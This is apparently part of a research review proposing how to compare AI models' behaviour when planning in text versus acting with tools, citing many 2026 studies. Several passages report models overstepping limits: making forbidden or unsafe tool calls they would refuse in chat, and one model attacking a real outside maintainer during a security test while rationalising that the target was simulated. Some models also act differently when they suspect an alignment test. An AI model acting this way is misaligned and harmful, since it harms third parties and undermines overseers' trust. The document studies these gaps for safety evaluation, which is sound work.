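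Another weakness is that the chat prompts don't mention tools, while the tool prompts name particular tools to use. A model that refuses one and acts on the other may be responding to the presence of tools, to the instruction to use a named tool, or to both. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. *Mind the GAP* offers a partial check, because half of its prompts named the tools and half only described the goal. Naming the tools made a significant difference to only one of the six models, GPT-5.2, which then avoided forbidden calls about 10 percentage points less often. All of those runs had tools available, though, so they don't test the effect of adding tools. The system prompt also changed the results a great deal in both studies.

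Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was lower when the prompt came with tools, and in all five, lower activity was associated with more unsafe calls. Each model had the same weights in both settings, so the lower activity came from the different prompts. Restoring the activity to its level in chat eliminated between 13% (Llama) and 90% (Gemma) of the unsafe calls, mostly because the models stopped calling tools. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Activity along this direction therefore seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how it acts. It is also an imperfect measure of refusal, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse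 more often.

### Newer models

All the models in the two studies with a text-only condition date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range, with 30 models, five languages and 108 clearly unethical workplace requests, but like *Mind the GAP* it gave the models tools in every run. A language model judged the results and classified 8.6% of the 16,822 tool calls that did more than look something up as combining a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. That figure is uncertain because, in a sample of 83 Portuguese cases that one of the researchers also labelled, a third of the judge's labels in this category were wrong.

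Three of the more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, made no such calls in 6,480 cases each, so they had no gap between words and actions to measure. Gemini also completed all 110 harmless control tasks, so it wasn't simply avoiding tools. These results don't show that the gap disappears in better models, because the requests in *Lumen-bench* were plain workplace instructions, whereas most in *Mind the GAP* were jailbreaks, and both studies measured behaviour over short sessions.

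The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap in much more capable models during long tasks. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the attack caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation. During long tasks, software regularly condenses the model's history into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers added up to 16 facts to one such summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer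 and the limits of the test.

After about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

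The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it so often treated the environment as simulated.

The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The two conditions also gave the models different numbers of chances to go wrong. A model that continues for 50 turns can start an attack at any point, whereas a model that answers a question responds once. Because the question asks for a judgement rather than a plan, the experiment resembles a comparison of stated with revealed preferences, and it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would have put the attack into a written plan.

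A clear advantage of the replay is that both conditions start from the same summary, so the model has the same information about its situation when it answers as when it acts. The other studies lack this shared history because each of their runs begins with a fresh request.

### From following rules to pursuing goals

These studies give good evidence that a checkpoint can behave differently when it has tools, but breaking a rule can indicate either more or less goal-directedness. In one of Yu and colleagues' published examples, the user asks for a transfer of twice the permitted amount. The text-only model refuses, while the model with tools finds a forbidden way around the limit and moves the full amount. The model with tools is therefore more directed toward fulfilling the user's request but less directed toward making only the transfers that the bank's policy allows. A tester has to specify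 the goal before using the violation rate to measure goal-directedness.

Violation rates also depend on both willingness and ability. In a separate evaluation by Järviniemi and colleagues with 100 simulated security tasks, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 stopped short, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A lower rate for such a model could just mean that the attack was harder. None of these safety studies corrects for ability as the GD score does.

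Among these experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues come closest to describing goal pursuit when they suggest that a pull towards finishing the task distorted Mythos 5's reasoning. All the clearly invalid arguments they found in its answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave more such arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. They call their evidence about causes relatively indirect, partly because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

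The pairing method is easier to reuse than the results. In the date program from earlier, a tester could give one checkpoint a set of similar repairs, once with tools and once with a request for a plan. Suppose the plans include a test of century years in 40 of 50 repairs, but the acting model runs that test in only 30 of those 40. The conditioned divergence would be 25%. The tester would also need to count how often the acting model ran the test in the other ten repairs, where the plans left it out. If it ran the test in all ten, the model would have included the test equally often in both interfaces, in 40 of 50 repairs, despite the 25% divergence.

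## How to run the comparison

The design in this section is a proposal, because no published study appears to have compared the two interfaces this way. The scoring comes from Everitt and colleagues, and most of the other parts come from recent experiments on feedback, plan execution and statistical equivalence.

### Four conditions on the same tasks

Each task instance, such as one set of blocks or one faulty program, goes through four conditions with the same checkpoint.

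| Condition | What the model starts with | What it produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only plan | The task description | A written plan | A fixed executor carries out the plan |
| Inspected plan | The description and the results of a read-only inspection | A written plan | The same executor carries out the plan |
| Blind acting | The same as for the inspected plan | Tool calls | The calls take effect, but the model doesn't see the results |
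| Acting with feedback | The same as for the inspected plan | Tool calls | The model sees each result and can respond |

For the date program, the text-only planner gets the faulty function and the error message. The inspected planner has also read the test file, so it can find the test for 1900. In blind acting, the model can edit the file and run the tests, but each call returns only confirmation that the harness received it. With feedback, the model sees which tests fail and can try again.

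The inspection should happen only once per task. The tester lets the model read what it wants, saves the transcript, and starts the inspected planner and both acting conditions from copies of it, so all three have the same information. This also removes differences in inspection effort from the comparison, so the tester should report separately how much the model read.

Moving from the text-only plan to the inspected plan adds information. Moving from the inspected plan to blind acting changes the interface, while the model has the same information and still gets no feedback. Adding feedback then shows how much the model gains from seeing results. Each step also changes something else. Inspection makes the input longer. Blind acting needs a different instruction ("do this" instead of "write a plan for this"), removes the executor, and makes the model issue every command itself. It is also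 an unusual situation, and a model that gets no results may treat its tools as broken.

The closest published match is *Run, Read Back, Refine* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 449 tasks that involved writing scripts for chip-design software. The model passed 19.7% of tasks without tools, 68.6% when it could search the documentation, 68.8% when it could run scripts without seeing the results, and 76.5% when it saw the full results. The 0.2-point gain from running scripts without seeing the results is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so in this setting, acting without seeing results did not measurably improve performance.

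These figures are pass rates, so they don't measure how much of its ability the model used. The first step is probably so large because a model can't guess the software's obscure commands. Liu and colleagues also hid disabled tools from the model, so the tool list changed with the condition.

A comparison of goal-directedness should use the same list of tools for both interfaces, because the list alone can affect plans. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, added irrelevant tools to the descriptions that models saw. GPT-5's share of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its share of correct choices for the next few steps fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. The text-only planner should therefore get a description of every command the executor can run, even though it can't call any of them.

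The system prompt can matter even more. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested agents at Chinese chess with a full view of the game and with a restricted one, which also used a different system prompt. On one set of positions, Gemini won 48.3% of games and GPT-5.5 won 39.7% in the full setting, but only 20.0% and 9.5% in the restricted one. When only the board updates and the commands for querying the board were removed from the full setting, the models still won 41.7% and 38.1%. Most of the drop in the restricted setting therefore came from its other differences. Removing only the query commands lowered each model's win rate by about 15 points, more than removing both sources of information did, so the effects of separate changes don't simply add up.

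Hiding a single result may not be enough either, because the agent can get the same information another way. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) hid an error message that an agent had already seen, and in all nine cases the agent ran another command and got the same error back. When Liu and colleagues removed the documentation search, the share of runs in which the model looked up commands by querying one of the programs directly rose from 49.0% to 86.7%. In blind acting, the harness therefore has to hide the output of every tool, including file-reading tools, once the model has taken its first action.

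### Turning a measuring task into a planning task

The Information Gathering task, in which a model measures blocks and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them, converts easily into a planning task. The planner states how many times to measure each block and how to choose two, and a short program carries out the plan. An example plan is "Measure each block nine times, average the readings, and stack the two blocks with the highest averages."

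Each reading in the task has a 10% error. Averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of readings, so nine readings cut it to a third. The last column of the table shows how often the averages would correctly rank an 8 cm block below an 8.5 cm one.

| Readings per block | Typical error for an 8 cm block | Chance of ranking it below an 8.5 cm block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 cm | 67% |
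| 3 | 0.46 cm | 77% |
| 5 | 0.36 cm | 83% |
| 9 | 0.27 cm | 90% |

The tester can compare the number of readings the model plans with the number it takes when acting. If it plans nine readings per block but takes three, its typical error is 0.46 cm instead of the 0.27 cm its plan would have given. This comparison does not require a baseline, a ceiling or a judge.

Blind acting, in which the model doesn't see its readings, gives a fairer comparison with planning because neither the planner nor the actor can react to a reading. A model that sees its readings can sensibly stop measuring short blocks early. Blind acting requires a command that stacks the two blocks with the highest averages without showing the model those averages. The same command should be available when the model has feedback, so that the tools stay the same.

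The tester also has to limit the number of readings, for example to 40 in a task with four blocks. Without a limit, a planner could request 1,000 readings of each block without penalty. Even with the limit, a planner can write "nine times" in two words, while taking nine readings of each block requires 36 separate commands. Adding a command that takes several readings at once would let the tester check whether this extra work causes any difference between the planned and actual number of readings.

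For the inspected plan, the inspection could be one reading of each block. The planner could then assign more of the 40 readings to the blocks that look tall.

### The executor

For the blocks, the executor can be a simple program. A plan for repairing software or using a website is written in ordinary language, so a person or another language model has to carry it out, and the choice of executor affects the result.

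*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as planners and executors of web tasks in every combination. It used 158 tasks that agents without a separate planning step had failed in all 25 attempts, so success rates were low. About 2% of runs succeeded when GPT-4.1 mini carried out its own step-by-step plans, and about 5% when Gemini 2.5 Flash carried them out. Gemini's step-by-step plans ranked best of the three with GPT-4.1 mini as the executor and worst with Gemini as the executor. Each combination solved fewer than 20 tasks, so this ranking could easily change in a repeat. Relying on one executor would still be risky, so a comparison should use at least two.

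All planners should also use the same plan format, because format can affect the success rate. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote its plans as a narrative and carried them out itself, its success rate rose from about 2% to about 4%.

*Plan-and-Patch* (2026) gives a usable specification for a language-model executor. A small model, Qwen3-8B, receives the goal, the current state, the complete plan, the history and the permitted actions, and outputs one action at a time. It has to follow the planned steps in order. The run ends on success, environment failure, too many invalid actions or too little progress, or after 60 planned steps or 1,000 tokens. A plan that the software can't parse counts as a failure.

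The executor must not improve the plan. If a plan for the date program leaves out the tests and a capable executor runs them anyway, the planning score will reflect work that wasn't in the plan. Using the tested checkpoint as its own executor causes a similar problem, because its behaviour when acting would then affect its planning score. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores the quality of a plan separately from how closely an agent follows it. The judge of plan quality sees only the goal, the available tools and the plan, and is never the model that wrote the plan. A tester could use the score for following the plan to check how often the executor departed from its instructions.

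### A baseline and a ceiling for each interface

The GD score measures where the achieved return falls between a random baseline and an achievable ceiling, and both the baseline and the ceiling can differ between interfaces. Suppose random behaviour earns 10 points on some task. When acting, a model earns 16 points out of an achievable 18. When planning, it earns 14 out of an achievable 15.

| How the tester scores the model | Random | Achieved | Achievable | GD score |
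|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 10 | 16 | 18 | 0.75 |
| Planning, with its own ceiling | 10 | 14 | 15 | 0.80 |
| Planning, with the acting ceiling | 10 | 14 | 18 | 0.50 |
| Planning, with its own ceiling and a baseline of 12 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 0.67 |

The planner scores slightly higher than the actor when measured against its own ceiling. If the tester uses the acting ceiling instead, the planner seems much less goal-directed, although it did nearly as well as its skills allow without feedback.

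The last row shows that the choice of baseline can also reverse the result. If the executor builds a finished tower from any plan the format allows, a random plan always produces one, but random commands often don't. Random planning might therefore earn 12 where random acting earns 10, and the planner's score would drop below the actor's. Testers can use the finished-tower baseline of Everitt and colleagues in both interfaces, but they should report the results with both baselines if the choice changes which interface scores higher.

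The ceilings for acting and planning differ mostly because a planner can't respond to failures, and the difference grows with the length of the task. If a task has five steps and each fails 20% of the time, a fixed plan succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while an agent that can retry each step once succeeds about 82% of the time. A planner that succeeds in 33% of runs on this task may therefore be using its full capabilities.

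This ceiling depends on what the plan format allows. If repeating a completed step does no harm, a plan can list every step twice and reach the same 82% without any feedback. Conditional steps such as "if the block falls, stack it again" can also raise the ceiling. The tester has to set these rules before estimating the ceilings and tell the planner what they are.

To estimate the ceilings, the tester can run the subtask method of Everitt and colleagues separately in each interface. For acting, this is the existing Height Estimation test. For planning, the model writes a plan for measuring one block, the executor carries it out, and the tester records the error. The tester then feeds both sets of errors into the same simulation. For a task this simple, the tester can also simulate every allowed plan and find the best. A strong model's planning ceiling should be close to the best plan's result.

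*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a different ceiling for tasks in which the model has to get information from people before it plans. The researchers gave the same model every hidden fact and measured how far its plan fell short of the best one. They subtracted this shortfall from the one they measured when the model had to ask for the facts, and called the difference the "asking gap". The method could estimate a ceiling for the inspected plan in tasks that don't divide neatly into subtasks, because it shows how well the model plans when it doesn't have to find the information itself.

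The researchers also let models revise rejected plans. With at most two revisions, average loss fell from 0.60–0.98 to 0.42–0.62 across models. They used the initial plan to measure asking and reported the final plan only as a measure of recovery, since a rejection often revealed which part was wrong. A planner that revises a rejected plan has received feedback, so its score belongs with the acting conditions.

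### How much feedback is worth

Published estimates of the benefit of feedback range from almost nothing to a tenfold difference, so testers have no standard correction to apply to planning scores.

The largest effect comes from robotics. In *VLCP* (2026), a vision-language model writes code that controls a robot. The model failed almost every task when it wrote the code only once, and it completed about ten times as many tasks when it rewrote the code every 50 steps. The simulator, the tasks and the rest of the system were the same in both cases.

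Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, found a smaller effect. Three models planned how a simulated robot should sort objects into a basket or onto a plate, in four sets of tasks. The open-loop and closed-loop planners started from the same plan, but the closed-loop planner could replan once. It placed all the objects more often in all 12 combinations of model and task set, with an average improvement of 21.7%. Seven of the 12 differences were statistically significant.

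Replanning did not clearly help the models follow the rules about which object went where. The closed-loop planner followed them better in one combination and worse in three, and none of the differences was significant. Wang and colleagues think one chance to replan wasn't enough to fix logical errors. Replanning more often didn't reliably improve the results either, because it also gave the models more chances to make new mistakes.

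Sun and colleagues compared models' complete plans with their predictions of the next one to three actions after a partial run. All 12 models did better at predicting the next actions, by 3 percentage points (GPT-5) to 41 (InternVL3.5-241B). These gaps reflect both the value of feedback and the length of the task, because choosing three actions is easier than planning a whole sequence. Most tasks also differed between the two sets, although a gap remained when the researchers matched 300 of them.

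For software repair, the value of feedback depends on its quality. *ExecCritic* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 fixed 81.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, without extra tests. It fixed 85.7% with model-written tests and 89.7% with the correct tests. On a harder set, model-written tests added only 0.7 points, while correct ones added 11.8. Poor feedback can also lower the repair rate. A smaller Qwen model fixed 61.2% of problems without tests, but only 57.3% when it relied on tests that Qwen had written.

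The amount of detail in the feedback matters too. In the chip-design study, telling the model only whether its script had passed raised its score by 3.1 points, while giving it full results raised it by 7.7. With only pass/fail feedback, the model made 43 tool calls per task, compared with 26 with full results, probably because it was guessing at what had gone wrong. In *AsgardBench* (2026), a set of 108 household-style planning tasks, every model did better when told why an action had failed than when told only whether it had succeeded.

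Limiting the number of actions is a poor way to reduce feedback. On one part of the chip-design tasks, Liu and colleagues let the model run its scripts at most one, three or ten times, and it passed 63.8%, 69.1% and 77.7% of tasks respectively. It passed 71.1% when it couldn't run scripts at all. Allowing one run was worse than allowing none, partly because tight limits left some attempts unfinished. In blind acting, the tester should keep the same action limit as with feedback and hide only the results.

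Models also don't always use the feedback they get. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that commercial coding agents changed their code after running it in only 49.2% of repair tasks (67.5% for Claude Code, 31.0% for Codex). Most repairs needed only one edit, so ignoring the output was often reasonable. But a model that stops after a failed test gives up a chance to improve that no planner had. The tester should therefore record what each model does after a failure, as well as the final score.

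### The mode gap and its uncertainty

The mode gap is the acting score minus the planning score for the same checkpoint and goal. In the example with separate ceilings, it is 0.75 − 0.80, or −0.05. The four conditions give several possible gaps. Blind acting minus the inspected plan comes closest to isolating the effect of the interface, while acting with feedback minus the inspected plan is closer to how people use the products. The tester should choose the main gap before collecting data, because the largest gap in the results will often be partly due to luck.

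The tester should pair scores by task instance, because some tasks are harder than others in every condition and pairing removes this shared variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GD scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.30 in each interface, and the two interfaces' scores have a correlation of 0.6. With 40 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 0.067 without pairing and 0.042 with it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) puts the smallest effect that a study would detect 80% of the time at 2.8 standard errors, which here is a gap of about 0.19 without pairing and 0.12 with it.

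Some published comparisons don't use the pairing in their data. Wang and colleagues ran both planners from the same 50 starting positions but used a test for unrelated runs, so some of their non-significant differences might have been significant with a paired test. Liu and colleagues also treated their conditions as independent, and say that a paired analysis grouped by task would only narrow their intervals. Pairing usually does narrow intervals, but grouping by task can widen them, because their original calculation counts five runs of one task as five independent pieces of evidence.

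A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, can account for both the pairing and the repeated runs:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set. Each time a task comes up, include all its runs in both interfaces.
2. Resample the subtask results too, and recalculate the achievable returns from them.
3. For each interface, average the achieved, random and achievable returns over the drawn tasks, and calculate a GD score from the three averages.
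4. Subtract the planning score from the acting score.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval for the mode gap.

Everitt and colleagues use a similar bootstrap for each model's score. They resample the three-, four- and five-block tasks separately, so that each sample has the same mix of difficulty. The comparison of interfaces should use the same method.

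Averaging the returns across tasks before dividing matters because the GD score becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the baseline. Suppose one task has a baseline of 10 and a ceiling of 18, and the model earns 16, for a score of 0.75. A second task has the same baseline but a ceiling of only 10.2, and the model earns 10.3 by luck, for a score of 1.5. The average of the two scores is 1.13, which would mean more than full goal-directedness. If the tester averages the returns first, the score is 0.77, because the model gained 6.3 of a possible 8.2 points across both tasks. The second task has little influence on this score because it accounts for only 0.2 of the 8.2 points.

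The tester should also exclude tasks whose ceiling is too close to the baseline in either interface. The tester has to set this rule in advance and drop each excluded task from both interfaces, so that the two scores are based on the same tasks. As a further check, the tester can score each task separately and use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Arghal and colleagues used to compare their agent's performance on original and transformed grids. The test ranks the paired differences by size, so one extreme score counts for no more than the highest rank.

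### Deciding when two interfaces count as equal

To show that a model is about equally goal-directed in both interfaces, the tester needs an equivalence margin, the largest gap in scores that would still count as no practical difference. A gap that isn't statistically significant is not enough, since a small study will miss most real differences.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) uses a rule with three outcomes. Two systems count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin. If it doesn't, they count as different when the difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the result is inconclusive otherwise.

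With a margin of 0.10 and the invented variation above, a measured gap of −0.05 from 40 tasks has a 90% interval from about −0.12 to 0.02. The interval extends past −0.10 and includes zero, so the result is inconclusive. With 160 tasks, the interval runs from about −0.085 to −0.015. The gap is now almost certainly real, but it is too small to matter by the tester's standard, so the interfaces count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) reports real cases of this in a comparison of English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Four of 12 models showed a significant difference between languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 percentage points, within the margin of 10, so the paper counts those models' results as equivalent.

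*The Organization of Inference* (2026) failed to establish equivalence using 40 task-level paired differences and a margin of 10 percentage points in the success rate. The two estimates were −10.00 and −9.58 points, at the edge of the margin, and the tests gave p-values of 0.500 and 0.471. A result exactly on the edge gives 0.5 because the true gap is then as likely to be outside the margin as inside it. The study set its margin in an internal protocol, but its archived materials give no reason for choosing 10 points.

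The margin has to be chosen before the results are seen, because almost any result can pass a margin chosen afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed, and describes these margins as limits on how large the effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence. A tester could report the same figure alongside the main result so that readers can apply a stricter standard.

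A published finding could help set the margin for the GD score: performance changes when the system prompt encourages a model or tells it that its answer doesn't matter. The tester could run those two prompts on a separate set of tasks, measure the difference in GD score between them, and set the margin at half that difference. Any undetected gap between modes would then have to be smaller than the effect of changing a few words in the prompt.

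### Running MEG and the pooled choice test on the same data

MEG is also simple to calculate for the measuring task. The tester restricts the model to 1, 3, 5 or 9 readings per block, in both the inspected plan and blind acting. Each run then contains one decision with four options, so the maximum score is log 4, or about 1.39, in both interfaces. The executor runs each option many times, and the average tower height serves as that option's utility. Acting with feedback doesn't fit this scheme, because the model makes a new decision after every reading.

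The tester should estimate the probability of each option from how often the model chooses it over repeated runs. Arghal and colleagues did this with ten runs per grid. They couldn't use the model's output probabilities, because after the model has reasoned to a move, the probability of that move is close to 1 regardless of the initial uncertainty.

MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over recorded runs gives an unbiased estimate of MEG. This is true for a fixed β, but choosing the best β on the same runs biases the estimate upward. A model that picked options at random would almost never pick them in exactly equal proportions, so some β would fit its choices slightly better than chance and the estimate would be above zero. The tester can avoid this by fitting β on half the tasks and calculating the score on the other half.

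For the pooled GARP test, each run gives the model a budget of credits, a price for a reading and a price for an attempt to stack a block. Stacking sometimes fails, so spare attempts are useful. The tester varies the prices across 25 budgets, uses the same 25 in both interfaces, and records how many readings and attempts the model buys. Blind acting is again the better match for the inspected plan, because a model that sees its tower standing has no reason to buy another attempt. The control pools two sets of choices from the same interface, so it needs a second round of 25 budgets in each interface.

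## What can distort the comparison

Even a well-designed comparison can produce a mode gap unrelated to goal-directedness, or hide a real one. The gap grows if an error lowers the planning score and shrinks if it lowers the acting score. Some errors change the gap in a predictable direction, which helps a tester judge whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

### Capability measured in the wrong interface

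In the earlier example, the acting ceiling was 18 points and the planning ceiling was 15, and using separate ceilings gave a mode gap of −0.05. Using the acting ceiling for both interfaces raises the gap to +0.25, and using the planning ceiling for both raises it to +0.40. Only the second mistake produces a warning sign, an acting score of 1.20, which is above 1. The first produces a planning score of 0.50, which looks like ordinary low effort.

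The ceilings can be far apart. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), researchers let Qwen3 models run code during a long reasoning task, then turned off code execution but kept the history. The models got the next step right in 0% to 0.4% of trials, about the same as guessing among 220 options, and further attempts didn't help. The difference also varies between models, so no standard correction exists. On a set of maths problems in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), tools raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and by 10 for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

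A capability estimate also depends on how strictly the tester defines success. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counted a question as within a model's ability only if the model answered it correctly without tools in every run. Across four small models, the share of arithmetic questions classed as beyond their ability rose from 26% with five runs to 35% with 15. Both interfaces therefore need the same number of runs and the same rule for success.

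Separate ceilings remove most of this error, but a model can still hold back on the subtasks in only one interface. Suppose a model estimates block heights, either as a separate task or as part of building a tower. When planning, it chooses five readings per block in both cases. When acting, it takes nine in the separate task and five when building the tower. Its planning score will be about 1 and its acting score will be lower, even though it uses five readings per block for the tower in both interfaces. For simple tasks, simulating every allowed plan avoids this problem.

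### Wording of prompts and tool descriptions

A few added sentences can change a model's behaviour more than the interface does. Cartagena and Teixeira varied only the ending of the prompt. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16% of runs when the ending told it to call tools proactively, and in 73% when the ending told it to check authorisation first. This 57-point range was the widest of the six models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 21-point range was the narrowest. Call-logging software hidden from the models changed the rates by at most 2.7 points.

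The direction of such effects is hard to predict. Encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools made it use them less. Its average fell from 3.4 calls per run to 1.8, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain this.

The way the environment is described can also distort the comparison. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven robot tasks in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. One setting asked for a complete plan in robot commands. Each task paired a harmless instruction with a hidden hazard, and the share of runs with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. In one task, a mug was only a picture on a monitor, so trying to grasp it would damage the screen. When a text log described the mug as "on the screen", most models took it to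 be standing on the monitor, and the robot acted unsafely in 50 of 60 runs, compared with 30 when the models were given camera images.

Changing the software but not the content matters much less. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Alt ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through two harnesses and counted 28 and 27 unsafe runs in the text version of the control loop, and 35 and 38 in the simulator.

A tester can reduce the effect of wording by writing several versions of the prompts and using each version in both interfaces. If the gap between interfaces varies across versions with a standard deviation of 0.10, testing more tasks with a single version does not reduce that uncertainty, but averaging over five versions reduces it to about 0.045. The extra instructions that coding agents add in plan mode are part of the product, so they need separate treatment. The tester can measure the gap with and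 without them.

### Output format and the cost of calling tools

An acting model has to put its decisions into an exact format, while a planner can usually write ordinary sentences. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separated the accuracy lost to formatting from the accuracy gained by using tools. They used school maths problems, most of them with irrelevant text added, and changed one part of the setup at a time. The table shows the accuracy in four of their conditions.

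| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, no tools | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Prompt in tool-calling style, no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calculator that returns a placeholder | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

All three models scored 14 to 33 points higher without tools than with a working calculator. Scores fell most, by 28 to 54 points, when the models began calling a calculator that returned nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the tool-calling procedure, but waiting for a result and receiving a placeholder could be enough to make a model fail. Blind acting might cause similar losses. The overall loss from using tools also depends on the task, and was only 0.6 to 2.5 points on questions about supplied passages.

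Two studies disagree about whether newer models lose accuracy when they must give structured output. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard maths problems when it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found no loss for the same model on maths, and little or none for two other recent closed models, although all six open-weight models they tested lost accuracy on average. The difference probably comes from the setup. Fan's format required separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and the model often reached its token limit before finishing. Lee and colleagues used simpler formats.

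Models also do worse when they can't reason before making a call. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of Fan's problems in free text but only 10% when the software forced it to answer through a function call, because it then produced the call without reasoning. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), writing tool calls in ordinary language raised their accuracy from 69.1% to 87.5%.

A plan can also be usable despite mistakes that would make a tool call fail. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) cites a multilingual test in which GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% on English requests to 28.5% on Chinese ones. Models in the test often chose the right tool but filled in the values in Chinese, which the software couldn't accept. A person following a plan with the same wording might have understood it.

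These losses mostly lower the acting score and therefore the gap. The simplest control is to let the model reason freely before it writes a command or a plan. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy for the two models that had lost most. The subtasks should also use the same commands as the full task, so that the loss lowers the ceiling too. This corrects for only part of the loss, because a subtask normally needs fewer and simpler commands, and Fan found that the loss grew with the complexity of the format.

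### Limits on length, steps and effort

The same limit can affect the two interfaces unequally. With tools, Qwen3-Coder-30B used 43% fewer reasoning tokens on the maths problems in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, while GPT-OSS-20B used only 4% fewer. A token limit that cuts off Qwen3-Coder when it plans without tools might therefore not cut it off when it has them. Limits on steps affect only acting. During long security tasks, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the end of its context window, the most text it can process. They note that its attack rate of 8% might have been higher with longer runs.

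How the tester treats unfinished runs can reverse a result. Everitt and colleagues excluded them, which did little harm in their study because they were rare. Suppose that 20 of 100 acting runs hit the step limit and earn only the random return of 10, while the other 80 average 16. With a ceiling of 18, the acting score is 0.75 if the tester drops the unfinished runs and 0.60 if they are kept. A planner that gives a single answer rarely fails to finish, so dropping these runs raises the acting score relative to the planning score. The tester should keep them and score what the model had achieved.

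Memory can also differ between the acting and planning interfaces. In Alt's control loop, the model could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, and it saw camera images only from the last three turns. A planner writing one answer can see all its reasoning, so this setup probably lowers the acting score.

The tester can set limits well above what either interface normally uses, fix the same reasoning effort for both, and report how many runs reach a limit. Products that plan with a stronger model and act with a cheaper one would also lower the gap. To address this, the tester can turn off automatic model selection and record which checkpoint answered each request.

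### Asking changes the answer

Asking a model what it intends to do can change what it does. In a first test, Cheng and colleagues let four small models answer questions with a calculator or a search tool available. In a second test, they asked each model whether it needed a tool, yes or no, before telling it to answer the question. Asking first changed whether the model called a tool on 18% to 49% of questions. Chance probably explains little of this, because the models always chose the most probable next token in the first test, so repeated runs should give nearly the same output.

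Asking a model whether it needs a tool can strongly affect whether it uses the tool. Without being asked first, Llama 3.1 8B called the search tool 27% of the time on a set of factual questions. When Cheng and colleagues first asked whether it needed the tool, it said no for every question and never used it. The other models also tended to act in line with their answers, although those answers poorly predicted when they needed help.

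A tester who asks for a plan and then lets the model act in the same conversation will probably find a gap that is too small, because the model is likely to stick to what it wrote. Separate sessions prevent this. The timing of a question can also change the answer. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Mythos 5, when asked later in the task, was more likely to say that the maintainer it was attacking was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. A tester who wants a plan partway through a task should copy the transcript at that point, request the plan in the copy, and let the original continue.

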